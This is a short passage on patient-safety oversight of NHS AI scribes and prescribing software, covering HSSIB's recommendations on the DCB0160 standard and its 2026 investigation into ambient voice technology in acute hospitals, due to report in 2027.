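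HSSIB's findings come mostly from interviews, so they don't show how many hospitals have these problems. Prescribing software also differs from a scribe, but the same two standards apply to both. HSSIB recommended outside checks on related NHS information standards and more help for hospitals. It also asked the Care Quality Commission to include compliance with DCB0160 in its assessments of prescribing software.

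HSSIB then announced an investigation into scribes on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), a week after the MHRA published its guidance. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are not fully understood, and that national work has focused more on efficiency than on risk. The investigators will ask how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who is accountable, locally and nationally, for the scribes' safety. They are concentrating on adult patients in acute hospitals and expect to report in summer 2027, by which time suppliers will probably have replaced many of the models hospitals use today.
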